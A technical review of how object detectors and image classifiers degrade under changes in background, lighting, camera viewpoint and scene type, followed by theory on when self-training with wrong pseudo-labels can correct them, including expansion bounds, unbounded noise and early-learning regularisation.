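Replacing the background with photographs of other places tests its effect more directly. The researchers pasted the only labelled object in each of 1,079 photographs onto 30 new backgrounds. The rAUC ranged from 0.78 for RF-DETR to 0.93 for YOLO26M. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, and false detections fell by 33% to 61%. In photographs with several objects, misses rose less, by 24% to 72%.

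False detections fell partly because the researchers chose backgrounds with no detectable objects, which gave the detectors less to mistake for something else. This choice does not explain the increase in misses, since the number of objects stayed the same.

One would expect a detector to do best when the new background is typical for the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how typical a background is with normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an object and a kind of place occur together with how often they would by chance. It ranges from −1 (never together) through 0 (chance) to 1 (always together). A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a zen garden.

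Detection was best when the background's suitability score was near zero and worse at both extremes. To find out which step had failed, the researchers counted the objects that had at least one candidate box overlapping them by half or more, with a class score of at least 0.01. That count fell by 22.5% with the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, 3.6% with the middle fifth, and 9.9% with the most suitable fifth. When a candidate did form, the largest average drop in its score was 3.3%. Unsuitable backgrounds therefore reduce detection mainly by preventing the detector from producing a usable box.

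The drop in the most suitable surroundings is harder to explain. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector has learned very specifically how, say, a car on a street looks, and that a pasted car doesn't match in lighting or size. They found a weaker version of the same pattern in unedited photographs, where AP50 was 23–35% lower for objects in the least typical surroundings than for those in the middle group, and 6–14% lower for objects in the most typical. They did not control for other differences between those photographs, though, and a typical kitchen scene may be more cluttered.

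Rotation nearly doubled misses, but the number of objects with a candidate box fell by only 1.6%, too little to account for the added misses. That count may have included all the unedited objects in each image, which would dilute the change. If it did not, the failure must come later in the detector.

The dependence on background comes at least partly from the training images. Retraining YOLO with about 11,000 edited photographs added reduced the number of objects it missed in ordinary photographs by 9–21% and raised its AP50 by 1.1–2.6%.

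### Lighting

In poor light, a camera records more noise and less contrast. Colours fade and edges that a detector depends on become faint, while headlights and wet roads add bright patches that are absent by day. Many camera traps switch to an infrared flash at night, which produces grey pictures, so coat colour no longer helps to identify an animal.

Comparing day and night images is usually unfair because they differ in what they show as well as in lighting. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *SATOYAMACT* by testing one species, the sika deer. Their dataset contains 12,642 animal pictures from camera traps in three areas of Japan where farmland and woodland mix, and about three quarters were taken at night in infrared. They left out clips from around twilight, when a camera may switch between colour and infrared.

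A classifier trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in night images, and one trained on night images recognised 75% of the deer in daytime images. A change in species cannot explain either shortfall. The paper does not report how well each classifier recognised deer in the lighting it was trained on, so the size of the loss is unknown. The gap between the two scores may be partly due to the amount of training data, since the dataset has three times as many night images as daytime ones to train on.

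These figures also measure only how well the models classify animals that a detector had already found. Inoshita and colleagues cropped the images with MegaDetector and kept boxes that scored at least 0.5, so the data exclude any animal that MegaDetector missed, such as a deer in the dark.

In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of an image fast DETR-family detectors rely on in clear daylight. For a confident detection, they mapped the parts the detector responded to most, then covered or blurred them. The score dropped sharply, whereas covering random areas of similar size left it almost unchanged. The score of a clearly visible object can therefore depend on a few small details. Darkness or rain may hide those details while leaving most of the object in view, which could explain why a detector misses an object that a person can still make out.

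### Viewpoint

A camera's position determines how large objects look, which sides are visible and where they appear in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high at 10 metres and about 43 at 40 metres. From directly overhead, only the person's head and shoulders are visible, so cues based on legs and posture disappear. *ContextShift* isolates the effect of size by shrinking objects, which roughly doubled misses and reduced false detections.

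In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of camera height, using CARLA, a driving simulator that can render the same streets from any height. They trained GUP Net, a three-dimensional detector that estimates each object's position and size in metres, on 25,000 images from the height of a passenger car. They then tested it on 500 scenes (5,000 images) from another simulated town, seen from the same height, from 0.70 metres lower (a small robot) and from 0.76 metres higher (a truck).

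Average precision at a 3D overlap threshold of 0.7 was 53.8 at the original camera height, 9.5 from the lower camera and 7.2 from the higher one. Oracle models trained at the lower and higher heights scored 71.0 and 62.3, so the change in height alone lowered average precision by about 62 and 55 points.

The cue that stops working is vertical position in the image. On a flat road, nearer objects appear lower down, and a detector trained at one height can learn to read distance from this. If the camera goes up by ΔH, an object at distance z appears fΔH/z pixels lower, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 20 metres away moves down by 38 pixels when the camera rises by 0.76 metres. Kumar and colleagues model a simple detector that estimates distance as

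ẑ = z_max − β(v − v₀),

where v is the vertical position of the object's centre, v₀ is the level of the optical centre and β is a positive constant. Raising the camera changes this estimate by −βfΔH/z, so everything seems too near. GUP Net behaved this way: its estimates were on average 0.63 metres too short from the high camera and 0.53 metres too long from the low one.

When the researchers replaced each predicted distance with the true one, average precision rose from 7.2 to 39.0 for the high camera and from 9.5 to 34.8 for the low one. Correcting every property of the boxes brought it to 82.3 and 78.4, close to the 85.2 that the same corrections give at the original height. GUP Net put cars in the wrong place but must still have been finding nearly as many as at the original height, because these corrections cannot add a box where the detector found nothing.

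Kumar and colleagues then added a second distance estimate, calculated from the known camera height, whose error runs in the opposite direction. Averaging the two estimates raised the scores to 27.3 and 19.5, recovering 37% and 16% of the gap without any training images from the new heights. This supports their explanation for the gap.

An ordinary detector draws flat boxes and does not need to know distances, so we should not expect its AP50 to collapse in the same way. There is less evidence on this kind of detector. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) reports tests of a detector on real construction-site objects, such as cones and barriers, in 210 combinations of object, angle and distance. The detector found all the objects within 4 metres but only 64.3% at 10 metres. It found more than 90% at viewing angles up to 30°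 and 77.1% at 75°.

Simulations with a wider range of heights also found that models generally do worse from farther away. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a search over camera heights from 1.5 to 7.5 metres and every tilt from horizontal to straight down. Recall was highest, at 90.6%, with the camera 1.5 metres up and pointing steeply downwards, and it fell above 5 metres as objects looked smaller. *TDBench* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on simulated views of identical scenes from 5 to 150 metres overhead. The models generally became less accurate at telling whether an object was present as height increased, but large objects could also be hard to recognise from very low down, where only part of them fitted in the frame.

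Real cameras rarely differ in viewpoint alone. Inoshita and colleagues compared seven camera positions in Wakayama, one of their regions, by training on six and testing on the seventh. When they trained only a simple classifier on a general model's fixed features, accuracy was 47.2% at the camera in a field and 66.1% at one in the upper part of a broadleaf wood. When they trained all the weights of another network, accuracy was 90.7% in the field and 86.6% in the wood, and the field camera moved from the hardest of the seven to the middle of the ranking. Vegetation and the mix of species also differ between these positions, so the results show how much accuracy can vary within one small area, but not how much of that variation is due to camera angle.

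### Scene type

Moving from street photographs to holiday snapshots changes which objects appear, how many there are and how large they look. Small and distant objects are hard for the candidate step because few pixels represent them. Crowds cause errors later, when many detectors delete any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. In a dense group, this can remove a correct box for a person standing behind someone else. A change in the mix of classes mainly affects the last step, where a model trained mostly on one class tends to favour it in doubtful cases.

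Vision models can also learn the typical size of an object as a cue. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) traced much of the performance loss in three-dimensional detectors moved between countries to differences in car size. As with camera height in the CARLA experiment, the detectors had learned a pattern in their training data that did not hold elsewhere.

In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) compared scene types using two-dimensional bounding boxes. They trained the same Faster R-CNN design separately on each of four datasets, two of everyday photographs (COCO and Objects365) and two of driving scenes (Cityscapes and BDD100K), and tested each version on all four. The datasets also look different to people, since 78 volunteers were right 84% of the time when judging whether two images came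 from the same dataset.

Each detector had an AP (a stricter measure than AP50) between 19.8 and 40.2 on the dataset it was trained on. In the twelve transfers to another dataset, AP was between 1.5 and 28.6, even though Chakraborty and colleagues scored only the classes that both datasets share.

To check whether differences in class names alone explained the loss, they also converted each predicted class to the most similar class name in the target dataset. This raised AP by 1.2 to 3.6 points, which leaves most of the loss unexplained. Some of the remaining loss may still come from labelling conventions, because renaming classes doesn't correct for differences in how datasets draw boxes.

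Scene type cannot fully explain the results either, because transfer between the two driving datasets gave an AP of 27.5 in one direction and 2.5 in the other. (The paper's text and table disagree about which direction is which.) Swapping one dataset for another also changes the country, camera, weather and time of day all at once. No experiment here varies scene type alone as cleanly as CARLA varies height.

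A change in the mix of classes can produce errors that a confidence threshold will not catch. In the Japanese data, raccoon dogs dominate in one region, deer and boar in another, and deer and macaques in a third. Inoshita and colleagues trained the simple classifier on two regions and tested it on the third, Wakayama. Accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 83.9% and 81.6% when they held out each of the other regions instead. The classifier labelled some hares, boars and raccoon dogs as deer with a probability of 0.97 to 0.99.

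Keeping only the more confident half of the model's predictions in Wakayama raised accuracy to 81.5%, so almost one in five would still be wrong if used as pseudo-labels. In the region with the best accuracy, the same rule would have left only about one error in a hundred, so a threshold that works in one region can't be relied on in another.

### Missed objects and false ones

In most of these experiments, detectors fail by missing objects. Zhang and colleagues found the same with simulated weather. Starting from detections on clear daytime images, they gradually degraded the images. The share of missed objects rose steadily, while the share of detected objects given the wrong class stayed low and rose only slightly, and the share of false detections fell slightly.

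They also trained RF-DETR on clear daytime street images and tested it on separate sets of images taken in other conditions. The last two columns of the table below compare each condition with clear daytime.

| Test images | AP50 | Objects missed | Change in AP50 | Change in objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 68.6 | 8.6% | – | – |
| Clear night | 56.4 | 11.9% | −12.2 | +3.3 |
| Rain at dusk | 52.6 | 16.9% | −16.0 | +8.3 |
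| Fog by day | 48.2 | 28.6% | −20.4 | +20.0 |
| Rain at night | 33.5 | 26.7% | −35.1 | +18.1 |

The detector missed more objects in every condition. The extra misses are enough to explain most of the loss in AP50 in fog, but not at night. On a clear night, the detector missed only about three more objects in every hundred, yet its AP50 fell by 12 points. AP50 was by far the lowest in rain at night, although the detector missed more objects in fog.

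Some of this discrepancy may come from the averaging. AP50 weights the seven classes equally, while the miss rate weights every object equally and so mostly reflects the common classes. In rain at dusk, for example, AP50 was 81.3 for cars and 33.5 for motorcycles. A detector could miss most motorcycles without raising the overall miss rate much. Alternatively, the detector may give more true objects the wrong class at night, or rank more of them below false detections. Zhang and colleagues give no counts of false detections for these test sets, so the cause cannot be determined from the table.

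The claim that missed objects are the main error is therefore well supported for altered backgrounds, small objects, simulated weather and fog, but uncertain for night. It does not hold for the changes in camera height in CARLA, where the model found the cars but misplaced them. It also does not apply to classifiers that receive ready-made crops, since they do not have to find objects.

Where it does hold, pseudo-labels from a detector in a new environment will be mostly correct but incomplete. The missing labels will be for the objects that the environment makes hard to see, and ordinary retraining will then treat those objects as background. Lowering the score threshold can recover an object that has a low-scoring box. In *ContextShift*, this recovered part of the lost recall, but a substantial part did not return even with the threshold close to zero, because the detector had produced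 no box for the object. Retraining methods that try to recover such objects need another way to find them.

### Limits of edited and simulated images

Editing an image can introduce flaws that no real environment would produce. A pasted object may have a visible edge, and its shadow and perspective will usually be wrong for the new background. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated their background test with five levels of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing and brightness matching. Misses rose at all five levels, by varying amounts. Blending adjusts edges and brightness but does not add a shadow or correct the perspective, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

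Simulated scenes can also produce odd results. In CARLA, detectors trained and tested at an unusual camera height scored higher than the ordinary detector did at car height. A higher camera sees over obstacles, which might explain the raised camera's better scores, but Kumar and colleagues have no explanation for the low camera's. There is little real-world evidence to check these results against, although *2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* (2025) reports that three-dimensional detectors that work well on vehicles often fail on raised roadside cameras.

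Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, asked whether artificial drone images would lead someone to choose the same model as real images would. In one test, they used an image generator to add road debris to real drone photographs. All four models scored lower on the 200 artificial images than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order on both sets.

The results differed in a test on traffic images, where four detectors scored higher on 446 artificial images than on 1,610 real ones. A different detector ranked first on the artificial images, and three of the six pairwise comparisons reversed. The artificial images also showed different scenes, including fires and street vendors, so artificiality was not the only difference, and the researchers did not calculate margins of error for this test. They also found that their artificial collections had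 too few small objects. Detectors are most likely to miss small objects, so a test set with too few of them will make a detector look better than it is.

Even a perfect simulation of a single change would not show how changes combine. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a clear night lowered the score by 12.2 points, rain at dusk by 16.0, and rain at night by 35.1. The drop for rain at night is larger than the other two added together (28.2), even though that sum counts some of the darkness twice.

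## Theory of when training on wrong labels can correct them

Retraining on pseudo-labels can help only if the student's predictions differ from them more often where they are wrong than where they are right. Theorists have worked out several conditions under which this happens, but nearly all their results are about classifiers, which give each image a single label.

### A ceiling on target error

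The best-known result about domain shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h that sorts images into two classes, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the share of target images that h gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is the same for source images. Two classifiers of the chosen type may disagree on a different share of images in each domain, and the largest such difference over all pairs is half the distance d(S, T). The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type achieves. If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 18%.

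The proof compares h with the best shared classifier, h*. Whenever h is wrong on a target image, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on target images. By the definition of the distance d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate on source images. On source images, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

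Training a classifier to tell source images from target images gives an estimate of the distance without any labels. If the best such classifier misjudges 40% of the images from each domain, the distance is at least 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4, which adds 20 percentage points to the bound. If it misjudges only 5%, the distance is at least 1.8, which adds 90 points. Daytime and night pictures are easy to tell apart, so the bound for such a shift may exceed 100%, in which case it excludes no error rate. Ben-David and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested the theory on product reviews. With reviews of books or DVDs as the source and clothing as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above ½. The estimates were still useful for ranking sources, since more distant sources gave higher errors.

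Even a low upper bound on target error would not guarantee that retraining helps. The distance and λ depend on the two domains and the type of classifier, not the particular classifier, so retraining can change only the source error. Two students with the same source error therefore have the same bound, even if retraining improved one of them on the target and made the other much worse. Users also cannot check λ without target labels, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those to estimate it would not need to adapt a source model.

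Feature alignment aims to lower the ceiling by making the two domains look alike inside the model, but it can also raise λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each image is a single number. Source images lie between −1 and 0, and their true class is 1 above −½. Target images lie between 1 and 2, and their true class is 1 below 1½. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is right on every image in both domains, so λ is 0.

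Moving the source images up by 1 and the target images down by 1 makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1. They now match perfectly, but class 1 is the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. Zhao and colleagues also prove that when the mix of classes differs between the domains, as it did between the Japanese camera-trap regions, perfect alignment forces some error on at least one of them.

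Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a method without target labels is guaranteed to succeed only if the unlabelled images from the two domains are similar and some classifier does well on both. Both conditions are still needed under covariate shift, in which the correct label for any given image stays the same across domains. They also constructed pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where giving more weight to source images that resemble the target helps greatly in one task and does severe damage in the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which unlabelled target images provably help, although the number of images needed can grow without limit.

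### How correct neighbours can outvote wrong labels

Guaranteeing that training corrects wrong labels requires a further assumption about how the target images relate to one another. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that most wrongly labelled images have many near-copies with correct labels. If the student must give near-copies the same label, it cannot repeat the teacher's mistakes without also mislabelling many images that the teacher labelled correctly.

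The set B(x) contains every image within a small distance r of an image x, or of a permitted alteration of x such as a crop. Two images are neighbours if their sets overlap. The neighbourhood N(V) of a group of images V contains every neighbour of every image in V.

A class satisfies expansion with factor c if every sufficiently small group V within it has a neighbourhood at least c times as large:

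P(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P(V), 1},

where P is the share of the class. With c = 6, any group making up 2% of the pedestrian images has neighbours making up at least 12% of them. The classes must also be well separated. The separation error μ is the share of images for which the true class changes somewhere within B(x).

The theorem has two more conditions. In every class, the teacher must mislabel less than a third of the images, and c must be greater than 3. The value of c in the formula also cannot exceed 1 divided by the teacher's error rate on its worst class. The student's error is then at most

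2/(c − 1) × teacher error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

For a teacher that mislabels 12% of the images and a separation error of 0.5%, the guarantee depends on c as follows:

| Expansion factor c | Part from teacher error | Part from separation error | Student error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| 3.2 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |

At c = 6, the student makes at most half as many errors as its teacher. At c = 3.2, the conditions still hold, but the upper bound on the student's error rate is above the teacher's 12%, so improvement is not guaranteed. In this example, the bound equals the teacher's error rate when c is about 3.27.

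A high error rate in one class can weaken the guarantee for all classes. Suppose the same teacher, with 12% error overall, mislabels 30% of the motorcycles. Then c is at most 1/0.30, or 3.33, however well the images expand. The ceiling on error is then 11.7%.

The proof is easiest to follow with 1,000 images of one class, of which the teacher mislabels 120. Let c be 6 and ignore the separation error. Suppose the student gives every image the same label as its neighbours and disagrees with the teacher on exactly 120 images, the same number as the true labels do. Could the student repeat 30 of the teacher's mistakes?

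Those 30 images have a neighbourhood of at least 180 images. At most 120 of the 180 have wrong labels, so at least 60 have correct ones. The student treats neighbours alike, so it gets those 60 wrong and disagrees with the teacher on all of them. It also disagrees on the 90 mistakes it did not repeat. That makes at least 150 disagreements, which contradicts the assumption of 120.

By the same count, the student can repeat at most 120/(6 − 1) = 24 of the teacher's mistakes. If it repeats 24, it corrects the other 96 and can disagree with the teacher on at most 24 examples the teacher labeled correctly. That gives at most 48 errors in 1,000, the 4.8% in the table.

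For the general case, Wei and colleagues analyse a student trained to minimise

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement with the teacher + 2c/(c − 1) × inconsistency,

where inconsistency is the share of images whose predicted class changes somewhere within B(x). They prove that the student's true error is at most this quantity minus the teacher's error. The true labelling is one of the candidates. It disagrees with the teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong, and its inconsistency is μ. Whichever classifier minimises the objective must score at least as well as that, and substituting these two values gives the theorem.

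Without the inconsistency term, the objective would measure only disagreement with the teacher, and the student would minimise it by copying the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. This theorem therefore does not support plain self-training, which lacks the term. Many later methods approximate the inconsistency term by training the model to make the same prediction on strongly altered versions of an image.

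Expansion is a property of all the images that could occur, not of a training set, in which any two photographs are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator, to look for evidence that images satisfy the expansion assumption. For typical misclassified pictures, they searched everything the generator could produce and found correctly classified pictures close by. The nearest ones in a sample of 100,000 generated images were much further away. This makes the assumption plausible for generated pictures, but it does not give a value of c for real images of streets or forests.

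Even very simple data can have too small an expansion factor. Wei and colleagues show that classes shaped like bell curves in many dimensions have a factor of 1.5 with their default neighbourhood size. Tripling the neighbourhood radius raises it to 6, for groups of up to 16% of a class. But a larger radius also brings classes closer to overlapping, which raises μ.

Domain shift can break the expansion assumption. Suppose a tenth of the deer pictures are infrared night shots and the teacher mislabels them all. No small alteration turns a night shot into a daytime one, so the group's neighbourhood is roughly the group itself and its expansion factor is about 1. The group therefore has no correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh the errors. Pictures taken throughout dusk might help by linking the night and daytime shots.

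**Looser conditions.** The inconsistency term counts an image if even one picture in B(x) gets a different label, and real networks seldom meet such a strict condition. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives bounds that require consistency only on average. If a student gives an image and a random neighbour different labels 1% of the time, then for at least 90% of images no more than a tenth of the neighbours get a different label, and the bounds can use this weaker condition.

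The newer bounds also cover images that the teacher leaves unlabelled, for example when a confidence threshold removes doubtful predictions. Adapting Wei and colleagues' theorem directly to this case requires labels on at least two thirds of the images, but the newer bounds have no such minimum. In principle, one can also check the newer expansion conditions on a finite dataset, and Lang and colleagues did so in a limited experiment on text.

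They argue that students improve on their teacher because they cannot fit its mistakes without making other errors. Their example is a teacher that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one that starts from a pre-trained representation of sentence meaning does better than the rule. This poses a problem for self-training, where the student usually has the same design as the teacher and so can reproduce all of its mistakes.

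*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work and traces expansion to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher recognises, and a hard one, which it does not. For example, the teacher might correctly label a pedestrian standing half in shade by recognising the sunlit half, and the student can use that label to learn what the shaded half looks like.

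None of this work has removed the basic threshold on the expansion factor. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to class-weighted errors, which is closer to how AP50 treats rare objects, but it still assumes an expansion factor above 3.

### When a whole region gets the wrong label

*When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu et al., 2023) argues that many methods from the older literature on training with noisy labels rely on an assumption that domain shift violates. They assume that the noise is bounded, meaning that for any given image the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. This is normally true of labels from human annotators. But a model in a new domain can be wrong almost every time on a certain kind of image, so the noise in its pseudo-labels can be unbounded.

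They show how this arises with two classes that each form a bell curve. Let the class centres be a distance D apart, let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of each class, and let the whole target domain shift by a fraction α of D in the direction from class A towards class B. The source model keeps its old boundary, halfway between the old centres. Its error on the target is

½ Φ(−D(½ − α)/σ) + ½ Φ(−D(½ + α)/σ),

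where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The two parts are the contributions of class A and class B. For centres 2 apart and a spread of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Shift α | Error on class A | Error on class B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | below 0.01% | 25.0% |

Nearly all the new errors are in class A, whose images have moved across the old boundary. At a shift of about 0.39, the error rate on class A passes one third and the expansion theorem no longer applies.

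The errors are also concentrated near the old boundary. Suppose the old centres are at −1 and +1, with the boundary at 0. After a shift of 0.25 times the distance between them, the centres are at −0.5 and 1.5. An image at position 0.1 now belongs to class A with a probability of 96%, but the source model labels every image at that position B. Its error rate there is therefore 96%, compared with 50% for random labels, even though its overall error rate is only 8%.

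Yi and colleagues prove that when the data have many dimensions, even a tiny shift creates a region where the model is wrong with a probability of at least 99%. However, that region can contain almost no images. With 1,000 dimensions, the class centres in their proof are nearly 32 standard deviations apart. A shift of half a percent of that distance is enough to create the region, but the model would mislabel almost no images as a result.

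How much unbounded noise a real shift produces therefore has to be measured. Yi and colleagues examined each photograph's nearest neighbours in the source model's feature space on VisDA, a benchmark for moving from computer-made pictures to photographs. In every class, the model gave a large share of these neighbours a label that was wrong for the original photograph, sometimes with a confidence above 0.75. They acknowledge that this does not strictly meet their definition of unbounded noise, but it does show that copying labels from nearest neighbours can spread errors.

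**Why noise-robust losses fail there.** The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labelled class. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a wrong label on an image that the model confidently classifies correctly has a very strong influence on training. Noise-robust losses limit that influence. A simple one is 1 − p. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, lies between cross-entropy and 1 − p. It equals 1 − p when q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q approaches zero.

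Suppose many similar pictures of deer carry the label "boar" with probability η and "deer" otherwise. If the model gives "deer" a probability of p on all of them, the average loss under the simple rule is

(1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp = (1 − η) + (2η − 1)p.

With 40% wrong labels, the expected loss equals 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the model still does best by always answering "deer". With 96% wrong labels, it equals 0.04 + 0.92p, which is lowest at p = 0, so the model does best by always answering "boar". Minimizing the loss in effect gives similar images their majority label, which is wrong in a region of unbounded noise.

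With more classes, such a loss can tolerate more random noise. If errors fall evenly on all the other classes, the correct label stays the most common until the share of wrong labels reaches 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. For 12 classes, that is about 92%. A loss that could in theory tolerate 90% random errors can still fail on far fewer if they are concentrated in one region. Correcting the errors there requires evidence from outside that region's labels, such as the second model in the label-correction rule that Khodabandeh and colleagues proposed in 2019.

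### What a network learns first

Yi and colleagues look for that evidence in the student's own early predictions. A network trained on partly wrong labels tends to learn the broad pattern first, so for a time it gives many mislabelled images their correct class. If training goes on long enough, it memorises the wrong labels.

In the simplest case, two classes are centred at −1 and +1 with a spread of 0.5, and every image is mislabelled unless it lies at least 0.5 inside its own side of the boundary at 0. About 16% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that starts from zero takes its first step along the average of label × position, where the label is −1 or +1. Most mislabelled images lie close to the boundary, so they contribute little to this average. The step is still 92% as long as it would be with perfect labels, and with enough data it points in exactly the right direction. The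 resulting classifier misclassifies only 2.3% of all images and correctly classifies about 86% of the mislabelled ones.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version for this kind of noise, provided that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and the classes form tight clusters. Their guarantee is stated for the mislabelled images, but the proof averages over all images, and the mislabelled ones are harder because they lie near the boundary. If the mislabelled images are exactly those on the wrong side of the true boundary, even the ideal classifier gets all of them wrong, although the formula guarantees an accuracy above zero. The guarantee is also weak. For cluster centres 2 apart, it reaches 50% accuracy only when the spread is below about 0.04.

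The theorem also assumes that errors fall symmetrically on both classes. In the two-bell-curve example of domain shift, a shift of 0.25 put nearly all the errors on class A. The proof therefore does not cover the noise that motivated it, and the support for early learning under domain shift is mainly experimental.

Later theory gives some support to the general pattern. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a nonlinear student network that learns from the labels of a simpler, linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrected labels early in training, but training for too long could then make it worse. With little data, the student instead fitted the noise in its training data, which was harmless or harmful depending on how much data it had.

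**Early-learning regularisation.** One could simply stop training early, but without target labels it is hard to know when. Early-learning regularisation, which Yi and colleagues took from earlier work on ordinary label noise, instead keeps a running average of the model's predictions for each image:

ȳₜ = βȳₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)f(x),

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model currently gives to image x, and β sets how slowly the average changes. The method adds to the training loss a multiple of

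log(1 − ȳₜ · f(x)).

When the current prediction agrees with the average, the dot product is large and the logarithm is strongly negative, which lowers the loss. Suppose the average for a picture is 90% deer and 10% boar, and the pseudo-label is "boar". If the model's prediction stays the same as the average, the dot product is 0.82 and the added term is log 0.18, or −1.71. If the prediction changes to 90% boar, the dot product is 0.18 and the term is −0.20. Switching to boar therefore raises this term by about 1.5, which offsets some or all of the reduction in the rest of the loss from fitting the label.

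The method preserves the model's early predictions for a region just as strongly when they are wrong as when they are right.

### The 2023 tests on image classifiers

Yi and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks for source-free adaptation, in which the source images are no longer available. They used ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which are old by current standards, so the size of the gains may differ with newer networks.

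On VisDA, which has 12 classes, self-training with early-learning regularisation raised average per-class accuracy from the source-only model's 46.6% to 74.6%. On 40 classes from DomainNet, which shows objects in photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, average accuracy over 12 pairs of styles rose from 61.0% to 73.8%. On Office-31, a smaller benchmark of office objects, average accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.9%. The comparisons don't include a model trained on correct target labels, so the share of the gap recovered is unknown.

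The VisDA gains fall well outside the theorems' conditions. The expansion theorem requires an initial error below one third, and only three of the 12 classes met that requirement. Accuracy on knives still rose from 6.3% to 97.1%, while accuracy on trucks fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. The conditions are therefore sufficient for improvement but not necessary, and when they are not met, the theory does not explain why accuracy rose for knives but fell for trucks.

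Gains were much smaller when Yi and colleagues added the regularisation to three methods designed for source-free adaptation. NRC, the best of the three on VisDA before the addition, improved from 85.4% to 85.8% on VisDA and from 76.4% to 79.4% on DomainNet. Without the regularisation, all three methods still outperformed regularised self-training on VisDA, and two did so on DomainNet. Much of the 28-point gain on VisDA was therefore achievable without the regularisation.

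As the theory predicts, generalised cross-entropy and two other robust losses did better than plain cross-entropy but worse than early-learning regularisation. One of those losses beats early-learning regularisation on ordinary noisy datasets, so their ranking reverses when the noise comes from a model under domain shift. Yi and colleagues suggest that real pseudo-labels contain both bounded and unbounded noise, and that robust losses deal with the bounded part.

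A method that corrects labels once per pass through the data also did poorly, apparently because it acted too late. With pseudo-labels, the networks began memorising errors within the first pass. When the researchers gave the same mislabelled images random labels instead, memorising took at least several passes. They attribute the difference to unbounded noise.

The student's starting point may also explain the result. The student began as an exact copy of the model that had made the labels, so it already gave the wrong answers and had nothing to memorise. The random labels contradicted its starting predictions, so it had to learn them one by one. Testing a freshly initialised student would help distinguish between the two explanations.

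Early-learning regularisation remains in use. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) applies it to labels that a language model has given to items in a network, such as linked documents. It also sets a different confidence threshold for each part of the network, because labels of one class may be reliable in one part and poor in another, and a single threshold cannot handle errors concentrated in one region.

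### Newer results on students and teachers

Recent theoretical work mostly concerns a strong student that learns from a weaker teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the expected difference in error between the two depends on how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. This fits the expansion argument, in which a student improves by not fitting some of the labels. They also found that adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction in the usual loss, consistently improved students. Yi and colleagues tested a robust loss that includes reverse cross-entropy, and it also helped, though less than early-learning regularisation.

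Such results are less reassuring under domain shift. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports experiments in which the teacher learned from one distribution and labelled data from another. With this shift, students rarely closed as much of the performance gap between the teacher and a fully supervised student as they did without it.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It analyses data in which some feature, such as water around a boat, usually goes with a class but does not define it, and proves that this feature causes no more error in the student than in the teacher under one condition. The guarantee holds when unusual cases, such as boats on land, are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labels, but a new domain often changes that proportion.

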